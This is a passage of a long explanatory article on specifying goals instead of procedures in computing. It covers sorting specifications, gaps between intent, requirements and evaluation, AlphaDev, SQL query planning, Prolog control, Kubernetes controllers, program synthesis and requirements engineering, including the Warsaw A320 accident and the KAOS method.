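# Stating goals instead of steps in software and machine learning

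## Goals, procedures and the parts of a goal-driven system

A person can give a machine either a procedure, which is a list of steps to carry out in a given order, or a goal, which is a statement of what should be true or what the machine should achieve. A goal leaves the steps open. Most programs are procedures, since a processor does little except execute one instruction after another, but goals also have a long history in computing. Anyone who queries a database describes the records they want, and the database software works out how to fetch them. Engineers train some learning systems by writing a rule that scores behaviour and letting the training process find behaviour that scores well. More recently, programmers have begun to describe software in plain English to an AI model, which then writes the code.

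Every goal-driven system needs someone to state the goal, a way to search for steps that achieve it, and a check on the result. When people see the result, they quite often find that they asked for the wrong thing. Sorting a list is a small task that can illustrate all of this.

### One task described twice

Here is a procedure for putting a list of numbers in order:

1. Take the first item and start a new list with it.
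2. Take the next item. Starting at the right-hand end of the new list, move left past every item that is larger.
3. Put the item down there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no items remain.

Given [3, 1, 4, 1], the new list grows from [3] to [1, 3], then [1, 3, 4], then [1, 1, 3, 4]. This is called insertion sort. *Insertion Sort, Correctly* (2024), a tutorial for a proof-checking language, notes that many people sort a hand of cards in roughly this way.

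The goal of sorting is to produce an output that is in order and contains exactly the input's items. Ullrich and Hack (2024) write this in symbols in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. If the input is r₁, …, rₙ and the output is o₁, …, oₙ, then oᵢ ≤ oᵢ₊₁ for every i below n, and every value x occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

Both conditions are necessary. A program could meet the condition on order alone by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted, and the condition on the items alone by returning the input unchanged. The condition on the items must also count repeats, because 1, 3, 4 has the same distinct values as 3, 1, 4, 1 but is missing one of the 1s.

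The goal leaves the choice of method open, since it doesn't include cards, new lists or moving left. Mergesort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and then merges them, meets the goal as well as insertion sort does. So do quicksort and heapsort. On long lists these three methods need far fewer steps than insertion sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. On short lists insertion sort can still be faster, according to *Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*.

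### A step at one level is a goal at the next

The same instruction can be a step in one procedure and a goal for the programmer who has to implement it. "Put this item in its place" is a step of insertion sort. For the programmer writing that step, the goal is to take an ordered list and one more item and return an ordered list that also contains the item. The *Sort* chapter meets this goal with a smaller procedure, which compares the item with the front of the list. If the item is no larger, the procedure puts it in front. Otherwise, it leaves the front item in place and repeats the process with the rest of the list.

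A step in a procedure can also be a goal that can be reached in different ways. For example, many fast sorting programs use a step that compares two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Ullrich and Hack show two ways to do this on an ordinary PC processor, one with four instructions and one with three. Sorting is itself often a step in a larger task, such as finding the duplicates in a mailing list.

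"State the goal and leave out the steps" is meaningful only when it is clear which level the goal belongs to. Panchekha gives the example of the Fibonacci numbers, which a program can compute by plain recursion, with a loop over two variables, or by multiplying matrices. All of these programs satisfy the same end-to-end specification, so a proof that a program produces Fibonacci numbers cannot establish that the programmer implemented the matrix method correctly. Proving that requires a separate specification, one level down.

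*Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a page of university course notes, calls it a really bad idea to use a working procedure as the statement of the goal. The program would be correct by definition, however badly it served its purpose, and its accidental features would become as mandatory as its essential ones. One accidental feature of insertion sort, as written above, is that it keeps equal items in their original order, because an item moves left only past larger items. Heapsort does not guarantee this, so it would count as broken if insertion sort were the specification of sorting.

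A lower level can also force changes in the level above it. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, a 1982 paper, argues against the view that people should finish the specification before they start to build. In one of its examples, a programmer builds a stack, a store from which the last item in is the first one out, on a fixed-size array. The array may give the stack a maximum depth that nobody asked for, and the specification then has to change to include the limit.

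### Six letters and a loop

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on AI-written software, gives a compact notation for the parts of a goal-driven system. A shop's goal, for example, might be to have its orders listed by date.

| Letter | Part | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intent: what the people responsible want, written down or not | Orders by date, and orders from the same day in the sequence in which they came in |
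| R | Requirements: the recorded statement of what should hold | "The output is in order of date and contains exactly the input's orders" |
| M | Environment assumptions: what the builders take to be true of the world in which the program will run | Every order has a date, and the list fits in memory |
| P | Implementation: the program, configuration or learned behaviour | An insertion sort program |
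| E | Evaluator: whatever accepts or rejects P | A set of test lists with known answers |
| W | The real world | The shop's actual computer and its actual orders |

Work proceeds in a loop. A developer or an AI system writes a version of P. The evaluator returns a verdict, usually with some diagnostic detail such as the test list on which P failed. The developer revises P and tries again, with R, M and E fixed, until

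E(P, R, M) = pass.

A pass is evidence that P satisfies R under M, but the shop cares whether P satisfies I in W. One can be true while the other is false in three ways.

The requirement gap is the difference between R and I. In the shop, R allows two orders with the same date to appear in either sequence, and the program lists the later one first. Ullrich and Hack state that the order of equal elements does not matter for their programs. They are right about bare numbers, because one 5 can replace another, but two orders from the same day are not interchangeable.

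The model gap is the difference between M and W. A sorting program may assume that any two positions in a list add up to a number the machine can hold, which is false for a long enough list. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006), a post by a Google engineer, describes a failure of this kind in a binary search program, which finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the range to search. Jon Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it in the book *Programming Pearls*. It found the middle of a range by adding the positions of the two ends and dividing by two. In Java, the largest ordinary integer is 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion, their sum exceeds this limit and wraps round to −1,794,967,296. Dividing that by two gives a negative number, which can't be a position in a list.

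The bug went unnoticed for two decades because lists of a billion items were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch's own version in the standard Java library had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Mergesort has it too, because it also has to find the middle. The fix is to calculate the middle by adding half the distance between the two ends to the lower end. Bloch also had to correct the fix first proposed for C and C++, because it relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

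The evaluation gap is a different kind of gap because the fault lies inside the loop, where E accepts a P that breaks R under M. A crude example is an evaluator that tests a sorting program only on the list 3, 1, 2, and so accepts a program that always returns 1, 2, 3.

Very small programs seem easy to check completely. Ullrich and Hack study short machine-code programs that sort a fixed number of items and contain no constants, so they can only compare the items with one another. They conclude that such a program will sort every input if it sorts all n! orderings of the numbers 1 to n. A complete check would therefore take 6 test lists for three items and 120 for five.

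The argument works for distinct items but can fail when items are equal. Consider a program that uses only the allowed instructions to sort two items, a and b, with one spare register (a storage slot in the processor). If a is smaller than b, the program copies a into the spare register. If a is larger, it copies b into the spare register and puts a in second place. In either case, it then copies the spare register into first place. This sorts 1 2 and 2 1 correctly. Given 5 5, however, the program copies neither item into the spare register, so the last step replaces the first 5 with the register's old contents. An evaluator that tests only lists of distinct items would accept this program even though it can lose an item. Adding lists with ties fixes this with little extra testing. For three items, the number of lists rises from 6 to 13.

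A proof can cover every possible list, including those with ties. An exercise in the *Sort* chapter is to prove that inserting an item into an ordered list keeps it ordered, loses nothing and adds only that item, and then to extend the result to the whole sort. For fixed R and M, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap. It doesn't address the requirement gap or the model gap, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either is closed.

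### Specification, validation and verification

Engineers distinguish between specifying what they want, validating that it was the right thing to want, and verifying that they got it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety, defines a specification as a specific definition of desired system behaviour. Validation means asking "did I build the right system?" and verification means asking "did I build the system right?"

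In the shop example, the sentence about dates is the specification, and running test lists through the program is verification. Validation is closer to showing the staff a page of sorted orders and asking whether it meets their needs, which is when someone notices the same-day orders.

According to the *Sort* chapter, a programmer can prove that a program satisfies its specification (verification) but not that the specification is the right one (validation), because the real requirement is an informal one in somebody's mind. The chapter suggests gaining confidence in a specification by writing it twice, in different terms, and proving the two versions equivalent. For example, "in order" can mean that no item is larger than its right-hand neighbour, or that for any two positions, however far apart, the item on the left is no larger than the item on the right. If the two definitions turned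 out to disagree, at least one of them would contain a mistake. The method can't detect an omission common to both versions, and neither definition here specifies the order of equal items.

### Letting the machine look for the steps

So far a human programmer has supplied P, but a machine can also find it, for example through reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function, r, determines that number, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, so nobody has to write it by hand.

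Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) applied this to sorting in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. In their system, AlphaDev, the state is the program so far, together with the contents of memory and registers after running it on test inputs. Each action appends one machine instruction to the program. The reward has one part for correctness, based on comparing the program's outputs with the right answers, and one part for speed. The reward function serves as both R and E here, because it records what the researchers wanted and is also used to grade each attempt.

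A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code and runs commands over many turns. Its user normally states the goal in prose. The harness, as practitioners call it, connects the model to the job and consists of prompts, tools, an isolated workspace, memory and checkers. In Krentsel and colleagues' notation, the task description the harness supplies acts as R, the tools and permissions it exposes determine M, and the tests it runs implement E. A vague task description or a weak test suite can therefore lead to a bad result, however capable the model is.

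### What open steps gain and what they give up

When only the goal is stated, a search can find steps nobody would have prescribed. AlphaDev produced a program for sorting three items with 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human benchmark. The standard program computes the smallest of three values, A, B and C, after an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. Computing the smaller of A and B is therefore enough, which saves one instruction. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the resulting improvement to a widely used C++ library was up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 items.

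This did not require reinforcement learning. Ullrich and Hack later found such programs in about a hundredth of the time with a more traditional search on an ordinary notebook computer, and for three items they could list and time every shortest program. The freedom to choose among these programs came from the goal, and coding agents now use that freedom on larger problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that designs algorithms, some of which now run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

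Stating a goal instead of steps gives up control over whatever the goal leaves out or gets slightly wrong. When Mankowitz and colleagues used AlphaDev to search for programs that sort lists of fixed length, they used a low instruction count as a stand-in for speed, on the grounds that the two are closely correlated in such programs. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) timed a straightforward three-item sort that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. After subtracting the overhead of the test, AlphaDev's program took about 6% longer. That is one benchmark, and Neri says only that the simple version "seems faster", but a search for the shortest program won't necessarily find the fastest one.

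A goal can omit running time. A program that tries each ordering of the input until it finds one that is sorted satisfies the two-part sorting goal. For 20 items there are about 2.4 quintillion orderings, and at a billion a second the program could need 77 years. Someone who writes out the four steps of insertion sort doesn't have to think about ruling out such a program. Those steps also happen to keep the shop's same-day orders in sequence. Someone who states only the goal has to think of both running time and the sequence of same-day orders and add them to R, or accept whatever the search returns.

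## Languages in which the user states the result and the machine finds the steps

In a declarative language, a programmer describes the result and leaves most of the steps to the software that runs the language. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is the best-known example. Before running a query, the database software estimates the computing time and resources that different methods would need and compares them, so users rarely have to rule out absurdly slow methods themselves.

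### Database queries

In the 1960s, getting a single fact from a large database often meant writing a whole program. According to IBM's company history *The relational database*, databases then used rigid hierarchies and complicated navigational plans to represent the physical links between items on magnetic tape.

Programs also came to depend on how the data was stored. Codd (1970), in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, gives the example of a parts file sorted by serial number. A program that relies on this order is likely to fail if the order later changes. Codd argued that users "must be protected from having to know how the data is organized".

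In Codd's relational model, all data sits in tables, and shared values connect the rows of one table to the rows of another. A row in a shop's table of orders includes the customer's number, and this number is enough to find the customer's row in another table. Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers and 1,000,000 orders, and someone wants the orders from customers in Leith. In SQL, they could write:

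```
SELECT orders.id, orders.date
FROM customers, orders
WHERE customers.town = 'Leith'
  AND orders.customer_id = customers.id
```

The query doesn't specify which table to read first or how to match the rows. One plan is to compare every customer with every order, which takes 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 billion comparisons. Another plan, which returns the same rows, is to select the customers in Leith first and then find their orders using an index on the customer number (a lookup structure like the index of a book). If there are ten such customers with 1,000 orders each, the database only has to fetch 10,000 orders.

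The query planner, or optimizer, chooses between such plans. *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues, 1979) describes the planner of System R, an experimental IBM database. The planner keeps statistics on the data, such as the number of rows in each table and the number of different values in each index, and uses them to estimate the fraction of rows that will meet each condition. If an indexed column has 100 different values, the planner treats each value as matching 1/100 of the rows. For a column without an index, it uses a default guess of 1/10.

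The planner then multiplies the fractions together. If the shop's customers live in 100 towns, the estimate for the Leith query is

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 rows,

where the last fraction is the chance that a given order belongs to a given customer. For each plan, the planner computes

cost = pages fetched from disk + W × rows retrieved,

where W sets the weight of processor time against disk reads. It picks the plan with the lowest cost. The estimates matter because the best plan changes with them. If 500 of the customers lived in Leith, the index would lead to half a million orders scattered across the disk, and reading the whole table once could be cheaper.

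Trying every plan soon becomes impractical, as eight tables can be joined in 8! = 40,320 orders. Selinger and colleagues noticed that once some tables are joined, the best way to add the next one doesn't depend on the order of the earlier joins. Their planner therefore finds the most efficient plan for each single table, then each pair, then each set of three, and so on. Eight tables have only 256 subsets, although the planner may keep several plans for each, because a plan that delivers rows in a useful order can avoid a later sort. System R planned joins of eight tables in a few seconds. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) notes that many of today's planners still rely on decades-old frameworks.

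The planner's weak point is its estimate of the number of rows. Multiplying the fractions of rows that meet each condition assumes that the conditions are independent, and in real data they often aren't. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for cars whose make is Honda and whose model is Accord. Every Accord is a Honda, so the condition on the make rules out no further cars. If 1 car in 20 is a Honda and 1 in 100 is an Accord, a planner that multiplies will expect 1 match in 2,000 cars instead of 1 in 100.

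*Still Asking* revisits experiments that the same researchers published in 2015. They wrote 113 queries for a real database of films and compared several database systems' estimates of row counts with the true counts. For larger queries, the estimates were routinely wrong by a factor of ten or more. They then gave the true counts to a modified version of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Most queries ran at about the same speed as before, but a substantial fraction became much faster. With its own estimates, PostgreSQL 9.4 had failed to finish roughly 10% of the queries in a reasonable time. The researchers don't claim that their queries represent real workloads, though they see no good reason for a database to do badly on them. *Accelerating Approximate Analytical Join Queries over Unstructured Data with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes the same problem in a newer kind of query,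 which matches records by meaning. Bad estimates can raise the cost of such a query to 80 times the optimum.

A bad estimate makes a query slow but doesn't make its answer wrong, because the planner chooses only among plans that return the rows the query describes. The statistics are part of the environment assumptions, M, and here a gap between M and the real world only slows the query.

The planner's freedom to choose the steps can still reveal that a query leaves out a requirement. The Leith query doesn't specify a sort order, so the rows may come back in a different sequence after the planner switches plans. Adding "ORDER BY orders.date" doesn't settle the sequence of same-day orders, so the shop might get the sequence it wants for years and then lose it when the table grows and the planner switches to a more efficient plan. If order numbers rise over time, sorting by date and then by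 order number fixes this.

### Logic programming and the order of conditions

Kowalski's *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979) divides any algorithm into two components. The logic is the knowledge used to solve the problem, and it determines what the algorithm means. The control is the strategy for using that knowledge, and it affects only efficiency. With SQL, the user supplies the logic and the planner supplies the control. Prolog, which dates from 1972, applies the idea to programming in general. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules and then enters a query, and the system searches for values that make the query true.

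One statement can replace several procedures. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-line definition of joining lists to test whether a system counts as Prolog. With those two lines, a user can ask what [1, 2] followed by [c, d] makes, or which pairs of lists make [1, 2] when joined. The second question has three answers: the empty list and [1, 2]; [1] and [2]; and [1, 2] and the empty list.

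A programmer can also write the two-part goal of sorting as a Prolog program: S is the sorted version of L if S is a reordering of L and S is in order. This defines sorting correctly, but Prolog runs it very inefficiently. It takes the conditions from left to right, so it tries one reordering after another, which is the method that could take 77 years for 20 items.

Standard Prolog searches in a fixed order. It tries rules from top to bottom and the conditions within a rule from left to right, and when a condition fails, it returns to its most recent choice. Unlike a query planner, it doesn't look for a more efficient order. Körner and colleagues consider it important to have a default mode that is predictable in its use of steps and memory, but this means programmers have to choose the order themselves.

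John McCarthy's note *Coloring Maps and the Kowalski Doctrine* (1981) shows how much the machine's choice of steps can matter. The task is to colour a map of six regions with four colours. The Prolog program lists eleven pairs of neighbouring regions and requires the two regions in each pair to have different colours. When two neighbours have the same colour, Prolog undoes its latest colour choice, even if that choice was for an unrelated region.

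McCarthy borrowed a remedy from the mathematician Alfred Kempe. A region with three or fewer neighbours can be coloured last, because at least one of the four colours will always be free for it. Setting that region aside leaves each of its neighbours with one neighbour fewer, so some of them may then be set aside too. On the six-region map, every region can be set aside. McCarthy listed the same eleven conditions in an order that colours the regions in reverse, and Prolog then never had to revise a colour once it had found one that fitted the regions already coloured. The two programs are logically equivalent, but McCarthy wrote that in the second "the programmer has done the control". He suggested marking some lists of conditions as reorderable, which would let Prolog rearrange them.

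Order can also determine whether a program gives any answer at all. These two rules define which towns someone can reach by road, with ":-" meaning "if":

```
reach(X, Y) :- reach(X, Z), road(Z, Y).
reach(X, Y) :- road(X, Y).
```

Both rules are true statements about roads. But to find the towns reachable from town 1, Prolog tries the first rule, which requires it to find the towns reachable from town 1. It then tries the first rule again, and so on forever. *XSB* (2010), a paper on a Prolog system of that name, describes a program of this form that has two correct answers, but Prolog enters an infinite loop before deriving either. Kowalski's claim that control affects only efficiency is true of what the rules mean, but control can also determine whether Prolog returns an answer at all.

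XSB's remedy is tabling. The system records each question it starts on. When the same question comes up again, it suspends that line of search, gets a first answer from another rule, and then resumes the suspended search with the answers found so far. *Description, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Generic Design for Tabled CLP* (Arias and Carro, 2018) compares two logically equivalent versions of a program, one of which made the ordinary search run forever. With tabling, both versions finished and found every answer. The programmer still has to think about control, though, because tabling requires specifying which rules to table.

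### Keeping a declared state true

A database answers a query once, but some systems have to keep a goal true for months. Kubernetes, an open-source system that Google released in 2014, does this for programs running on a group of machines. Its users write files that describe what should be running, such as three copies of a shop's website. A program called a controller compares this declared state with the state it observes and makes changes to reduce any difference. It repeats this process for as long as the system is on.

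| Copies declared | Copies observed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Start three |
| 3 | 3 | None |
| 3 | 2 | Start one |
| 5 | 3 | Start two |
| 2 | 5 | Stop three |

The controller responds to a missing copy by starting another, regardless of whether the program crashed, a machine lost power, or someone stopped the copy by hand. If the controller restarts or misses a message, the next comparison reveals the same difference. By contrast, running a "start three copies" script twice would leave six running.

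This approach depends on accurate observation. When a machine stops responding, the controller can't distinguish a dead machine from a broken network connection. By default, Kubernetes waits about five minutes and then starts replacement copies of the website elsewhere, although the old ones may still be running. An extra web server does little harm, but two copies of a database program that write to the same files can corrupt them. For such programs, Kubernetes offers a different kind of declaration, whose controller starts a replacement only once it has confirmation that the old copy is gone. The shop may then have no database until an engineer intervenes. The person writing the declaration has to know which risk is worse.

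The controller cannot achieve some goals. If a bug crashes the website on startup, Kubernetes keeps restarting it, with pauses that grow to five minutes, but restarting doesn't fix the bug. If the machines have room for only two copies, the third waits indefinitely. Goals can also conflict. For example, a second controller might raise the number of copies to ten during a busy period while the user's file still specifies three. Each time someone reapplies the file, the number drops back to three. The usual solution is to leave the number out of the file.

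Kubernetes also counts a copy of the website as running when it answers every request with an error message, unless the user has added a health check that detects the errors.

### Finding a program from a logical specification

In program synthesis, the machine's output is itself a program. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, describes the classical aim as discovering a program in a restricted language that satisfies a logical specification. In symbols, the task is to find a program P such that

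R(x, P(x)) holds for every input x.

Suppose the goal is to return the larger of two non-negative whole numbers, a and b. The requirements, R, are that the output is at least a, at least b, and equal to either a or b. Programs may use only a, b, addition, and "if … ≤ … then … else …".

Checking every candidate program on every input is impossible because there are infinitely many pairs of numbers. A common solution is counterexample-guided refinement, which alternates between a search and a checker. The search proposes the shortest program that is correct on the inputs collected so far. The checker looks for an input on which that program violates R. If it finds one, the search adds that input to the collection and resumes.

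| Inputs collected (a, b) | Program proposed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| None | a | (0, 1): the output is 0, which is less than b |
| (0, 1) | b | (1, 0): the output is 0, which is less than a |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | a + b | (1, 1): the output is 2, which is neither a nor b |
| (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | if a ≤ b then b else a | None exists |

Three inputs are enough to lead the search to the right program. The last step differs from the earlier ones because the checker has to prove that no counterexample exists. A solver can do this here by considering two cases, a ≤ b and a > b. Even with a sound proof, the stated requirements can omit something the user wants. If the user had forgotten to require that the output equal a or b, the loop would have stopped at a + b, which is at least as large as both numbers.

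Long programs are difficult to synthesize because the number of possible programs grows steeply with length. *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama's 2018 course notes, compares two search methods using the problem of finding a whole number n such that 4n = 28. An enumerative search tries values one by one until it reaches 7. A symbolic search rearranges the equation and divides 28 by 4. Neither method is always better, since some equations are too complicated to rearrange.

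The design of the language also affects how much work the search takes. A sum of four terms can be bracketed in five ways, all with the same value, and a naive search may try all five. A grammar that permits only one of them removes the duplicates without losing any useful program.

### Finding a program from examples

Many users can't write a logical specification but can give examples. However, many different programs can fit the same few examples. Solar-Lezama imagines a user who wants the factorial function and supplies one example, factorial(6) = 720. The functions 120x and 20x² also give 720 when x is 6. Adding factorial(5) = 120 rules out both, but 600x − 2,880 fits the two examples and still gives −480 for 4 instead of 24.

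The user can instead demonstrate the calculation by writing 720 as 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. This makes the intended function much easier to infer, but the user then supplies part of the procedure.

Another remedy is to restrict the language so that most unwanted programs can't be written in it. Solar-Lezama defines a small language for lists, with operations such as sorting, joining and taking part of a list. The user gives one example: [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8] becomes [8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. Infinitely many programs in a general-purpose language fit this example, but the shortest one that fits in the small language correctly reverses any list. It removes the first item, reverses the rest, and puts the first item at the end.

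This success depends on the language being able to sort in ascending order but not in descending order. A single operation for sorting in descending order would also fit the example and would be shorter than the reversal program. The user would find the mistake only on trying a list such as [3, 1, 2], which becomes [2, 1, 3] when reversed and [3, 2, 1] when sorted in descending order. The designer of the language has therefore supplied some of the intent in advance by guessing what users are likely to want. Machine learning often does the opposite, searching a very expressive space, such as that of neural networks, with many more examples.

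### A narrow language and a trustworthy solver

These methods work best when the language is narrow, its statements have an exact meaning, and people can trust the solver. For example, the relational model defines exactly which rows a query describes, so a query planner's developers can show that two plans both return those rows and let the planner replace one with the other.

Restricting a language can make it possible to guarantee that the search for an answer ends. Datalog, for example, is roughly Prolog without the ability to build new compound terms, such as ever-longer lists. A Datalog program with a finite set of facts has only finitely many possible answers, so a tabled search must eventually end. Prolog can express far more, including programs that never finish, and no solver can guarantee an answer to every Prolog query.

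Trust in the solver matters as much as a narrow, exact language. Most people who write SQL never look at the query plan. If planners sometimes dropped rows, users would have to check every answer another way and would lose much of the benefit of stating only the goal. Kubernetes deserves a weaker kind of trust, because its controllers keep moving the system towards the declared state but can't guarantee that it gets there. Coding agents usually take instructions in plain English, which is neither narrow nor exact.

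### When users have to learn the hidden procedure

Critics of declarative languages object that users still have to understand the steps when something goes wrong. If a query takes an hour or a program never finishes, the user has to learn how the planner joins tables or how Prolog searches, which can be harder than understanding a procedure they wrote themselves. *Still Asking* acknowledges that query planning has a reputation as a black art, which typically takes decades to master. Constraint programming is a declarative method in which the user lists conditions that a solution must meet. The documentation of ECLiPSe, a constraint programming system, concedes that declarative programs have had problems with performance and scale, and that these problems led to a swing back to procedural programming.

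ECLiPSe keeps the declarative statement and adds explicit ways to control how the system evaluates it. Kowalski expected that separating logic from control would often let a programmer improve the control without changing the logic. For example, a database administrator can speed up the Leith query by adding an index or refreshing the statistics, without changing the query or the set of rows it returns. Speeding up a hand-written procedure requires changing the program itself, which could introduce a bug.

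A second reply is that users rarely need to learn the procedure. In early tests of System R, Selinger and colleagues found that the planner chose the optimal plan in a large majority of cases, even though it often misjudged how much work a plan would take. Planning a two-table join took about as much work as 5 to 20 database retrievals, and a program that ran many times needed this planning only once. They concluded that databases could support non-procedural languages with performance comparable to that of the more procedural languages of the time. More recently, Leis and colleagues reported that traditional planners already work so well in many cases that even a small overhead can rule out a new technique. Planners based on machine learning have done well on benchmarks but are not widely used in industry.

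The replies are more convincing for SQL than for Prolog. A database administrator can learn how the database runs queries so that the hundreds of people who write them don't have to, and most queries will never need attention. A Prolog programmer has to think about the search order from the start, because with the wrong order the program may never give an answer.

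## How requirements engineers turn a goal into a specification

A SQL query describes rows that the database software can read directly. Most goals concern things outside the computer, such as lifts, aircraft and hospital patients, which software can affect only through motors, screens and other devices. Requirements engineers find out what people want to be true in the world and then work out what a machine would have to do to make it true.

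### Requirements are about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave an influential account of this work in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). In a short summary of the paper, Zave writes that requirements are only about the environment. For example, the owner of a building wants the lift to come to a floor when someone there presses the button. The owner can state this requirement, R, without mentioning a computer.

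Programmers need a different kind of statement, because a program can't move a lift car directly. It can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors. An interface specification, S, covers only these points of contact, stating what the system senses and what it does in response. Jackson (1997) adds in *The meaning of requirements* that programmers should be able to build the machine from S without knowing anything more about its surroundings.

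The environment assumptions, M, connect the two. S is good enough if

M, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from M and S together. Zave and Jackson write K, for domain knowledge, where this formula has M, and Jackson's own paper uses E.

Jackson gives the example of a lift going up. S requires the machine to switch the motor on, wait until the sensor at the requested floor comes on, and then switch the motor off. According to M, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough. If a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches instead, it will stop 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the machine has done exactly what S requires.

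Writing down M can also show that no software will meet a requirement. Suppose the owner wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. An ordinary lift can't detect which passenger pressed a button or which one left, so the owner has to install new equipment or drop the requirement.

The logic also depends on what the words mean. Jackson warns against treating "flight" as a basic term in an airline's system, because people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two legs on different planes make one flight or two. Engineers should write down a rule for recognising what each basic term refers to in the world. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was on in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson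 thinks a clear rule for "shut" would have made this mistake harder to make.

### The thrust reverser and the Warsaw accident

Thrust reversers direct an aircraft engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Deploying them in the air can be disastrous, so the control system keeps them locked until the aircraft is on the ground. A common teaching example reduces the problem to three statements:

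- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available exactly when the system detects pulses from the turning wheels.
- M: wheel pulses occur exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows from M and S by substitution. Under S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are wheel pulses, and under M, there are wheel pulses exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

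On a wet runway, however, an aircraft can aquaplane: its tyres ride on a layer of water, and the wheels may not turn. If they don't, there are no pulses and the reversers stay locked, as S requires, while the aircraft slides along the runway and R is false. Testing the software against S would not reveal the problem, because the software has no bug. This is a model gap, because M is wrong about the real world.

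Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, credits the example to a 1995 book by Jackson and suggests that a wrong assumption about turning wheels might explain an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw. But according to the official report, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers didn't depend on wheel signals. They could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. Wheel speed did matter for the wheel brakes, and it was a second way to trigger the ground spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing.

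Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The reversers and spoilers did not unlock until the left gear was down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one pilot and one passenger died.

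The failed assumption was therefore closer to "both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway". It isn't obvious whether the aircraft was on the runway during those nine seconds, since one gear was down while the wings still carried much of the weight. A recognition rule of the kind Jackson recommends would have to settle this.

The wheel-pulse story illustrates a model gap well, but it doesn't explain the crash well. Aquaplaning did contribute to the accident, but by weakening the braking during the landing roll. The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause. They landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have aborted the landing. The commission also found that design features of the aircraft limited the use of its brakes. The crew had no emergency override for the reversers and spoilers, and the commission recommended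 studying one.

### From a goal to a specification with KAOS

An engineer can use Zave and Jackson's condition to check whether S is good enough, but not to find S. KAOS, a method van Lamsweerde and colleagues have developed since the early 1990s, starts from goals and works down to S. Van Lamsweerde illustrates it with a controller that releases a car's handbrake automatically.

The analyst collects statements from interviews and documents and asks "why?" and "how?" about each one. For example, someone might say that the brake should come off when the engine revs up. Asking why leads to the goal that the brake should come off exactly when the driver wants to start. Asking how leads to lower-level details such as sensors and signals.

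KAOS records the answers as a tree with two kinds of branches. OR branches are alternatives, any one of which would achieve the goal. The driver could press a button or give a spoken command, or the controller could infer the driver's wishes from the engine. AND branches are subgoals that together achieve the goal. If the designers choose the engine option, there are three of them:

- The driver presses the accelerator exactly when he or she wants to start.
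- The engine revs up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator.
- The brake comes off exactly when the engine revs up.

Where precision matters, the analyst can write goals in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at all times", and ◇ with a limit means "at some point within that limit". If the brake has to come off within one second, the goal is

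□(driver wants to start → ◇≤1 s brake is off).

The analyst can split this goal using a milestone, such as the engine revving up:

□(driver wants to start → ◇≤0.6 s engine revs up)

□(engine revs up → ◇≤0.4 s brake is off)

These two subgoals imply the original goal because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Van Lamsweerde's group collected general patterns of this kind and proved them correct once, so that analysts can reuse them without repeating the proof. The formula also makes an omission easier to notice. It requires the brake to come off when the driver wants to start, but it doesn't forbid the brake from coming off at other times. That takes a second formula:

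□(brake comes off → driver wants to start).

The analyst keeps splitting goals until a single agent can be responsible for each one. In KAOS, an agent is any active component, including a person, a device or a program. The controller can't be responsible for "the brake comes off exactly when the engine revs up", because it has no direct access to the engine or the brake. It receives a sensor reading and sends a signal to a motor on the brake. Splitting the goal once more gives the following assignment.

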